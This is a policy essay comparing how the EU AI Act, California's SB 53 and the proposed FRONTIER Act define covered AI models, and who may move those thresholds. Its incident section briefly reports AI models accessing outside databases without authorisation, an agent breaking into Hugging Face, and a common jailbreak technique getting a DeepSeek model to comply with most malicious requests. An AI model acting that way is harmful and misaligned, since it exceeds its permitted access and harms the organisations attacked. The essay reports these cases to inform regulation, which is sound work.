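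The American government then went back to Wassenaar to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* describes. They also narrowed some of the wording about tools that communicate with intrusion software. SecurityWeek still considered the definition too broad because it did not properly separate good uses from bad ones. The United States adopted a version of the control in October 2021, nearly eight years after agreeing to it.

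A broad definition can therefore pass easily when the people it burdens are not involved in the negotiations. In the simple model, a broad text has a low chance of adoption from the start, but here all 41 governments agreed, and opposition appeared only when one of them tried to apply the definition to its own companies. Consensus among officials was a poor predictor of whether the definition would survive.

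It is unclear whether the control reduced the abuse of spyware. Pegasus, the best-known spyware of the following years, came from the Israeli company NSO Group. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but largely follows its lists. The Israeli government could approve a sale even though the control clearly covered the product. In 2021, the United States restricted NSO Group by name.

Of all these cases, intrusion software is the closest to AI. It has no weight or part that an inspector can measure, people can copy it easily, and defenders use the same techniques as attackers. A definition that covered every AI model able to find and exploit software flaws would repeat the 2013 mistake, since companies use such models to repair their own products. The 2017 exemptions suggest that it is better to define the dangerous ability broadly and then exempt the work of finding and fixing flaws. But a researcher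 discloses a flaw to an identifiable recipient, while an AI developer releases one model to millions of users and cannot know which of them are fixing flaws.

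## Systems that fall between the categories

The laws on frontier and general-purpose models fit a company that trains a large general model and sells access to it. The table shows how the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, both in force, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, treat five systems that depart from that pattern.

| System | Real example | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
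| (a) Specialised biological model | Evo 2 | Probably outside the model rules, because it does not "generate language" | Outside: under 10^26 FLOP and not "designed for generality of output" | Outside, for the same reasons |
| (b) Agent that a third party builds from other firms' models | Manus | Inside as an AI system, but the model's provider has the model duties | Builder outside, because it has not "trained" a frontier model | Builder outside, for the same reason |
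| (c) Model used only by its developer | OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model | Outside unless "essential for providing a product or service" or it affects people's rights | Inside if above 10^26 | Inside if above 10^26, with wider duties |
| (d) Large model from a low-revenue or foreign company | Grok-3, Kimi K3 | Inside, wherever the company is | Light duties if above 10^26 but under $500 million in revenue | Light duties if above 10^26 but under either the revenue or the spending test |
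| (e) Open-weight model that someone else fine-tuned or distilled | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Modifier usually outside, below "a third of the training compute" | Modifier outside, unless "the person has used" over 10^26 | Probably the same, but less clearly worded |

### Biological design models

Evo 2, a model from February 2025 that generates DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters and took 2.25×10^24 FLOP to train, according to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Its training compute is over 22 times the European Commission's indicator of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, but the indicator also requires language, image or video output.

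Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examine this problem for ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. They find the Act ambiguous. Its preamble treats a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as signs of generality, and lists help with weapons development among the systemic risks. An annex on designating models mentions biological sequences. However, the preamble's examples of general models produce text, audio, images or video, and the Act never explains whether a model can be general within a single field. The Commission's guidelines resolve this ambiguity against coverage by stressing language and excluding models built only for "physical systems". They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

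One proposed remedy is for the Commission to drop the language requirement from its guidelines, which it could do alone. Another is for the EU to amend the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose. The first would do less than its proponents expect. They give 1.07×10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest ESM3 model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, but the usual formula gives only 6.5×10^21. The higher figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, especially since the Center for Health Security describes Evo 2 as double that model's size. The small version is the one anybody can download, and it would fall short of the Commission's compute indicator by a factor of 15 even without the language requirement.

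Researchers disagree about how dangerous such models are. Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, but they call this a subjective judgement based on the model's documentation. They also cite researchers who doubt that today's tools add much real-world risk. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* distinguishes the danger that a chatbot helps a novice do what experts can already do from the danger that a biological tool lets an expert do something new and more deadly. Rules designed for the first danger may do little about the second.

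In the United States, Evo 2 falls below the 10^26 FLOP threshold for training compute by a factor of 44. Laws against making biological weapons still apply to anyone who misuses it, but they don't require its developer to test it first. The EU's export controls on dual-use goods cover some biotechnology but do not list the weights of biological models.

### The separate line for biology

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, addressed this narrow danger with a second, lower threshold. It required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training used "primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to cover training plans, protection of the model's weights and safety test results. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set its own.

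Because the order joined the two tests with "or", it added biological models without changing which chatbots it covered. Lowering the general threshold to 10^23 instead would have covered Llama 3 8B, a small language model, and given many more developers a reason to object. One biological model appears to have already passed the lower threshold when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identifies xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model that exceeded it by a factor of six. Evo 2 and the largest ESM3 model would also have exceeded it, but the small ESM3 model would not.

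The word "primarily" left another gap. A developer could spend 5×10^25 FLOP on a model whose training data is 60% ordinary text and 40% biological sequences. The biological portion alone would use about nine times Evo 2's total compute, but the model would meet neither test. The Center for Health Security also notes that language models can now work directly with biological models, so two systems that look manageable separately may be more capable together.

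The order's permanent definition might have covered less than its provisional one. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a "dual-use foundation model" had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. A protein model would probably not have met these conditions, so if the Commerce Department had followed the definition closely, it could have dropped the biological models that the provisional test included.

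A separate threshold for biological models would still be easy to add, since few organisations train large ones. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that only a narrow set of these models warrants oversight, but that voluntary assessment will not be enough because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, often lack expertise in biosecurity and have no standard way to evaluate the risk. However, compute is a weak guide to which models belong in that set. One of the paper's criteria uses 10^26 operations as an example of very large compute, a thousand times the order's figure.

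A state might have trouble reviving the biology threshold if the FRONTIER Act passes. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A court would have to decide whether a biological model far below the bill's own threshold counts as "frontier AI" for this purpose.

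### Agents built from other companies' models

In March 2025, a start-up launched Manus, an agent that combined Anthropic's Claude with modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and gave them a web browser and other tools. The start-up did not need to train a large model of its own. Ansari argues that the abilities of such agents come as much from the surrounding software as from the model, yet compute thresholds count only the compute used to train the model.

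The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the view that agents need no category of their own. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply, though the Commission calls its thinking preliminary. The duties fall on different companies, and AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* points out that the model provider's compliance work does not cover the agent a customer builds.

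A provider's duties depend largely on what its agent is for. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems call for assessing an agentic system as a whole. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful without excluding high-risk uses. The provider of an agent sold as able to do anything would therefore have the full high-risk duties from December 2027. It could probably avoid them by stating clearly in the instructions and marketing that customers must not use the agent for hiring, lending or the other listed purposes.

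That exclusion would not address an agent that breaks into computers, which is closer to what the systemic-risk rules are for. Those rules require the model's provider to consider how people might use the model in agents, but the provider may not know which tools a particular builder has added. The Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, but the duties still fall on the model's provider.

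SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not cover the agent's builder, because a "frontier developer" must have "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. If the agent runs on a frontier model, that model's developer still has duties. Both texts exclude harm from a model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. But if a builder combines several models, all below 10^26 FLOP, then however capable the combination is, no one has duties under either text.

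Other laws partly fill this gap. Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists European rules on cybersecurity and financial services, and strict liability for defective AI systems from late 2026. Data protection law also applies, and the Spanish regulator published 71 pages of guidance on agents in February 2026. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would leave general laws in place and let states regulate the businesses and people who use AI, so a state could still write rules for agent builders, at least when they also operate the agents.

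### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The company said it did not plan to release a model with that level of ability for several months. A company can use such a model to write software, search for security flaws or help train its successor while the public has no access.

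Under the AI Act, the European Commission counts internal use as a release when a service for customers depends on it or when it "affect[s] the rights of natural persons in the Union". Ansari cites another scholar, Pistillo, who reads the Act more broadly, as applying to internal systems with few exceptions, but Ansari finds the resulting duties undeveloped.

American definitions are wider here. In the text from Counsel Stack, SB 53 covers a developer once it starts training a frontier model, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". But the law defines "deploy" as giving a third party access, so duties that start with deployment, such as publishing a report on a new model, don't apply to a model the developer keeps in-house.

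The U.S. House bill goes further. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and licensed assessors would examine internal use at the very large ones. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike SB 53, the bill would treat any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if it injures nobody.

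Where no AI law applies to a model, data protection law still covers the personal data it processes, and a company may be liable if its model damages someone else's computers. These laws mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

### Large models from companies with little revenue

xAI released Grok-3, the first known model above 10^26 FLOP, when the company was less than two years old. xAI is only an approximate example of a low-revenue developer, because SB 53 also counts the revenue of companies under common control, and Elon Musk controlled the social network X, whose revenue was well above $500 million. An independent start-up with the same model would have only the light duties.

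The FRONTIER Act's spending test does not close this gap, because a developer counts as large only if it also passes the $50 million revenue test. A start-up that spent $8 billion of investors' money and earned $40 million would not need a safety framework or an audit. It would still have to publish a report when it released a frontier model, disclose critical incidents within 72 hours and obey emergency orders.

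If that start-up also didn't release its model, it would not have to produce the report on release either, and only large developers must provide summaries of internal risk. This combination is plausible. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said at its launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It has not disclosed a model above 10^26 FLOP, but if it trained one without earning revenue, neither American text would require it to tell the government about the risks of ordinary internal use.

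The EU has no revenue test for model providers, and its rules apply to foreign companies "irrespective of whether they are established or located within the Union". A foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. The developer can avoid counting as the provider by clearly excluding the EU from distribution, as Tencent has done in the licences for some of its Hunyuan models. If a business builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, that business becomes the provider, even though it probably knows little about how the model was trained.

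The Commission can designate a foreign company's model and fine the company even if it never reports its compute, but the Commission would first need a good estimate of that compute. For an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which probably falls between the EU and American thresholds, anyone can count the parameters, but the estimate also depends on the number of training tokens, which is usually known only if the developer publishes it. The FRONTIER Act has the same practical problem with foreign developers who operate in American commerce. Export controls on chips still apply to such companies, but they limit the hardware a developer can obtain and don't require it to test the resulting model.

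### Fine-tuned and distilled models

In January 2025 DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written or filtered with DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 3.4×10^21 FLOP, roughly a two-thousandth of the compute Meta used to train the original. The model became much better at reasoning, but DeepSeek was far below the one-third of the original compute at which the Commission normally treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider.

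SB 53 adds the compute of the original training run to that of later fine-tuning, so a lightly modified copy of a frontier model could itself count as a frontier model. But it defines a developer by how much computing power "the person has used", so someone who spends $1,000 modifying a copy is not a frontier developer.

The FRONTIER Act omits those words. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model using enough computing power, and it also counts the original training run toward the total. A strict reader could conclude that anyone who fine-tunes an open model above 10^26 FLOP becomes a frontier developer. The Act's sponsors probably did not intend this, but its wording leaves room for a dispute that California's wording prevents.

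Even that argument doesn't apply to distillation into a separate model, because the larger model's training is not part of the smaller one's history. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the Senate's May 2024 text of California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed, also covered models trained with enough compute that developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This test could have covered efficient distilled models. The Assembly replaced it with the $100 million cost test, which narrowed the bill. The final version covered a fine-tuned model only if the modification used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost over $10 million.

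Rules on use still apply to modified models. The EU's new ban on sexual images of children and of people who have not consented, for example, applies regardless of training compute. According to Mayer Brown, it covers systems made to produce such images, systems sold without reasonable safeguards against producing them, and people who use systems to make them.

### Where the documented incidents come from

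*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes how risks from frontier AI that were recently hypothetical have now been documented. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without authorisation. The best-known cases involve the largest developers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The agent that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI models.

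In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. These decisions were precautionary and are not evidence that anyone used the models that way.

Attackers have also used uncovered models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, to write its commands. The usual formula puts that model's training compute at about 4.5×10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But the commands mostly collected information and copied documents, and an ordinary programmer could have written them without AI. That September, the US government's AI testing centre reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round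 safeguards, against 8% for American models. Weak safeguards make harm easier, but the test did not measure harm itself.

There is therefore little public evidence of severe harm from uncovered models, if "severe" means the disasters that frontier laws are meant to prevent. The evidence is much stronger for sexual images, which people have made in large numbers with modified open models. That harm matters for judging the EU's rules on use but is little help in judging whether a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers catastrophic risk.

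Missing reports could explain part of the imbalance. Anthropic can detect misuse because customers run Claude on its servers, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it on their own computers. Evaluators also concentrate on the strongest models. In a hypothetical case, 60% of serious incidents at covered developers become public, but only 10% of those elsewhere do. If the public then knows of 18 incidents at covered developers and 2 elsewhere, the true numbers are 30 and 20, and uncovered models account for 40% of incidents rather than the recorded 10%. Nobody has measured the real reporting rates.

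The reporting rules will not correct this. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but it defines such an incident as one involving a frontier model, as does SB 53. A legislature that later used these reports to decide whether its threshold was too high would find almost none about models below it, however many incidents those models had caused.

Underreporting is a weaker explanation for the absence of catastrophes. People would notice an engineered epidemic or a long regional blackout without any reporting law, although investigators might not discover which model had helped. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that uncovered models had not caused a disaster by late 2026, but poor evidence about near misses. It is also a weak guide to the next few years. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an ability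 that first appears at a covered company could soon be available in a model below the American threshold.

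## Who may move the line after a law passes

A sponsor who expects models below a threshold to gain dangerous abilities can still accept a narrow definition if the law lets somebody widen it later. But a company outside the definition has less reason to stay quiet about the bill if an official could later bring it in by regulation, so sponsors have to bargain over both the definition and the power to widen it.

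The simple model above gives a rough idea of what such a power is worth. Suppose the narrow bill, with coverage of 0.5 and a 0.7 chance of adoption, gains a clause that lets a regulator extend coverage to 0.9, and the clause lowers its chance of adoption to 0.6. With the same duties, the clause is worth adding if

0.6 × (0.5 + 0.4r) > 0.7 × 0.5

where r is the chance that the regulator uses the power. This requires an r above about 0.21. If the law's coverage would otherwise decay to 0.2, an r of about 0.05 is enough. But a power that no regulator will ever use is worse than none, because it costs votes and adds no coverage.

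### Who can act, and in which direction

| Power | Who decides | Direction | Evidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Up or down | State of the art, including better algorithms and hardware | Usually three months after adoption, or six if extended |
| EU designation | Commission, alone or after an expert alert | Brings in one model | Size, data, compute, users and other criteria | No fixed waiting period |
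| California review | Legislature, on a department's advice | Up or down | Technical developments and outside standards | Annual advice, then a new statute |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | An under secretary of commerce | Up only | Catastrophic risk, efficiency, costs and inflation | Review at least every two years, then 180 days' notice |

The European Commission has the widest power. *Recital 111* in the AI Act's preamble describes the Act's compute figure as an "initial threshold". Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a measure that changes details of an EU law without new legislation. The Commission decides when an amendment is necessary, so the duty would be hard to enforce. The article's two examples of technical change can also support opposite amendments. Better algorithms are a reason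 to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware may be a reason to raise it, because more developers can afford a large training run.

*Article 97* limits this power. The European Commission must first consult experts from every member state. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke it at any time.

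A delegated act is harder for governments to block than the original law was. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the whole Act. To stop a delegated act, opponents need a qualified majority of governments in the Council or a majority of all members in Parliament. A few reluctant governments could therefore have kept a lower threshold out of the original law but could not veto it now.

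The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used (or a substitute such as cost or energy), test results, and the number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

A designation can start with the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority can send the Commission a formal alert about a model. A third of the members can authorise a request for information from the model's provider, but the Commission's AI Office may refuse to pass the request on. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Commission could designate the protein model ESM3 despite its low compute, though it would first have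 to accept that the model is general-purpose.

California gives its officials much less power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, though the incident reports filed under the law will rarely concern models below the threshold.

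The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from January 2027, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the bill's $100 million cost test would have stayed fixed in the statute. Because a model had to meet both tests, the agency could have widened the law only slightly. At $2 a chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7×10^25 FLOP, so lowering the compute threshold below that would have added no models.

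Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, lets an under secretary of commerce raise but not lower the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending. It also requires the official to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. These provisions would conflict if models trained with 5×10^25 FLOP became dangerous, because the official would have to lower the compute threshold to cover them.

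The one-way power is in effect a promise to every company below the thresholds that only Congress can bring it under the law, which probably makes the bill easier to pass. But officials already find it easier to exempt a harmless case that a rule covers than to reach a dangerous one that it doesn't, and section 3(f) would make that difference a matter of law. The bill would also stop states from adding several kinds of duty on frontier AI, so a state might be unable to regulate the dangerous cases the bill misses.

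### A capable model at a tenth of the compute

Suppose the best public model of December 2026 took 5×10^26 FLOP to train, and in December 2028 another company releases an equally capable model that took only 5×10^25. That tenfold saving is a little faster than recent progress, since efficiency that doubles every nine months would give a sixfold saving in two years.

The EU's rules would cover the new model at once, because it is five times over the present threshold. However, if frontier models keep improving, its provider would have a good argument for an exemption, because a model that matches the best of 2026 will not be among the most advanced in 2028. If the Commission accepted this, the provider's extra duties would end, even though the model could do everything that had justified scrutiny two years earlier.

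The Commission might also have raised the threshold to 10^26 by then, in which case it would need to designate the model. Designation has a similar weakness, because the model must have capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. The Commission would have to wait until the model had attracted many users before it could rely on impact.

In California the model would fall below the threshold. The department could recommend a threshold of 10^25 in its January 2029 report, and the legislature could pass a bill that September. The change would normally take effect in January 2030, about thirteen months after the model's release, though a two-thirds vote could bring it into force sooner. If AB 1, the December 2026 bill, becomes law with its threshold of 10^25, it will cover the model from the start.

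Under the FRONTIER Act, no official could ever bring the model under the rules. The reviews every two years would consider only whether to raise the thresholds, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The EU does best in this example mainly because it started with a lower threshold. Its power to change the threshold hardly matters here, but it would if developers cut the compute needed for the same ability by another factor of ten by December 2030, to 5×10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. The Commission could lower the threshold in perhaps a year, including drafting and consultation, but would also bring in many weaker models whose developers had used their compute less efficiently.

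### Definitions that move by themselves

A legislature can avoid some of this delay by writing a definition that changes automatically. For example, Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act sets the line relative to the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation recommends that American law do the same to keep the category small.

A relative line stops covering older models even if they remain dangerous. Suppose a rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumed in its projections, the rule stops covering a record-setting model after about eighteen months, and its developer can keep selling it with no duties under the rule. A relative line also makes each company's status depend on what its competitors release, which it cannot know when it plans a training run.

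*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the EU's rule even more narrowly, as requiring a model both to have these advanced capabilities and to present systemic risk as the Act defines it. That would exempt an advanced but harmless model, though it adds a second question for the Commission and the provider to argue about.

The Institute for Law & AI discusses a related idea of covering models that regulators do not yet understand. American chemicals law works somewhat like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and anything not on the list counts as new and faces extra control. An AI model would leave the category once officials were familiar with its abilities and risks. It is difficult to decide when they are familiar enough, and a well-understood model can still be dangerous.

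A fixed capability test, by contrast, covers models trained with less compute as algorithms improve. The Senate's version of SB 1047 had one, pegged to the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model in 2024. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, the test would have reached models of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 without any action by a regulator. Developers could have applied it before training because it depended on the performance they could reasonably expect. Members of the Assembly removed it after critics said that the bill would stifle innovation.

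The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The testing body would consult companies and update the definition regularly. Capabilities are a more direct measure of danger than compute, but good tests of a general model are expensive and hard to design. The results also come only after training, which is too late for duties that apply during training.

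Developers would also have a reason to want their models to score badly. Suppose the law covers any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking problems. A model might solve 42% on its first attempt and 61% when the tester gives it better tools and ten attempts at each problem. The developer would prefer to report 42%, which would keep the model outside the law, even though an attacker would use the better tools and extra attempts. A regulator can reduce this problem by running the tests itself or specifying how much effort testers must make, but both require skilled staff and access to the model.

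A rule that combines several triggers is harder to escape by changing one feature of a model. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to replace a metric as well as update its value, which a power to change only the compute figure would not allow. The EU already combines compute with designation. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission, considers another measure, how widely people use a model. Each alternative trigger adds coverage but creates new opponents. If officials weigh many criteria together, as under Annex XIII, a company can hardly predict whether its model will be designated.

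### Objections to delegation

Critics of delegation object first that elected legislators should decide whom a law binds, especially when the duties are expensive. The EU answers this with the vetoes in Article 97. In the United States, Congress can delegate rule-making if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, although some justices want a stricter test. A power to change one number according to stated criteria should be fairly safe in court, but a power to redefine "frontier model" from scratch would be riskier.

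American agencies face a more immediate problem when their authority is unclear. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motor" covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small, and lost because the court deferred to the department. The Supreme Court has since ended that deference in *Loper Bright*, so a similar challenge would now have a better chance. Congress can largely avoid this problem by stating expressly who may change a definition and how. However, an agency with express power over a compute figure may be unable to switch to another measure when compute is no longer a useful one.

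Companies also object to uncertainty, since a developer may commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a model before learning that its status has changed. The FRONTIER Act's 180 days' notice is a reasonable solution for general thresholds. Designation is harder to plan for, because it is meant to cover a model that the published rule missed.

Agencies may also be too slow or too weak to use such powers well. American rule-making can take from several months to several years, and White House review often adds more time, though agencies can sometimes waive parts of the process. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Officials repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary computers improved, but the measure itself eventually became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective for several years. The EU's AI Office may also struggle because its safety team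 has only a few dozen people.

The usual argument for letting officials move the line, that legislatures are even slower, is persuasive when officials want to act and lack only the authority. The power does not help if they are short of staff or political support. Officials who can move the line in either direction can also narrow the law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise its threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Raising it to 10^26 would free Mistral Large 2 from the presumption of systemic risk. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, so the case for one is not only commercial.

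### Use of these powers by late 2026

The Commission planned to brief governments on the threshold in September 2025. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but gave low priority to new work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). There was no public sign of a new threshold by late November.

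The Commission also had not announced designating any model below the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission intended to rely on the Scientific Panel's alerts for the year from August 2025, before it gained its full investigative powers. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

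The Commission was instead using its ordinary powers on companies already in scope. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The newsletter also describes an open letter from civil-society groups, politicians and researchers who want the EU to check what providers declare, including their compute. Without such checks, moving the threshold would change duties only for companies that report honestly.

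The law has been in full enforcement for less than four months, which is too short to conclude that the Commission will never use its powers to widen it. The United States had few such powers available, because California's first review was not yet due and Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act. California legislators proposed a lower threshold in AB 1 before the department had given its advice.
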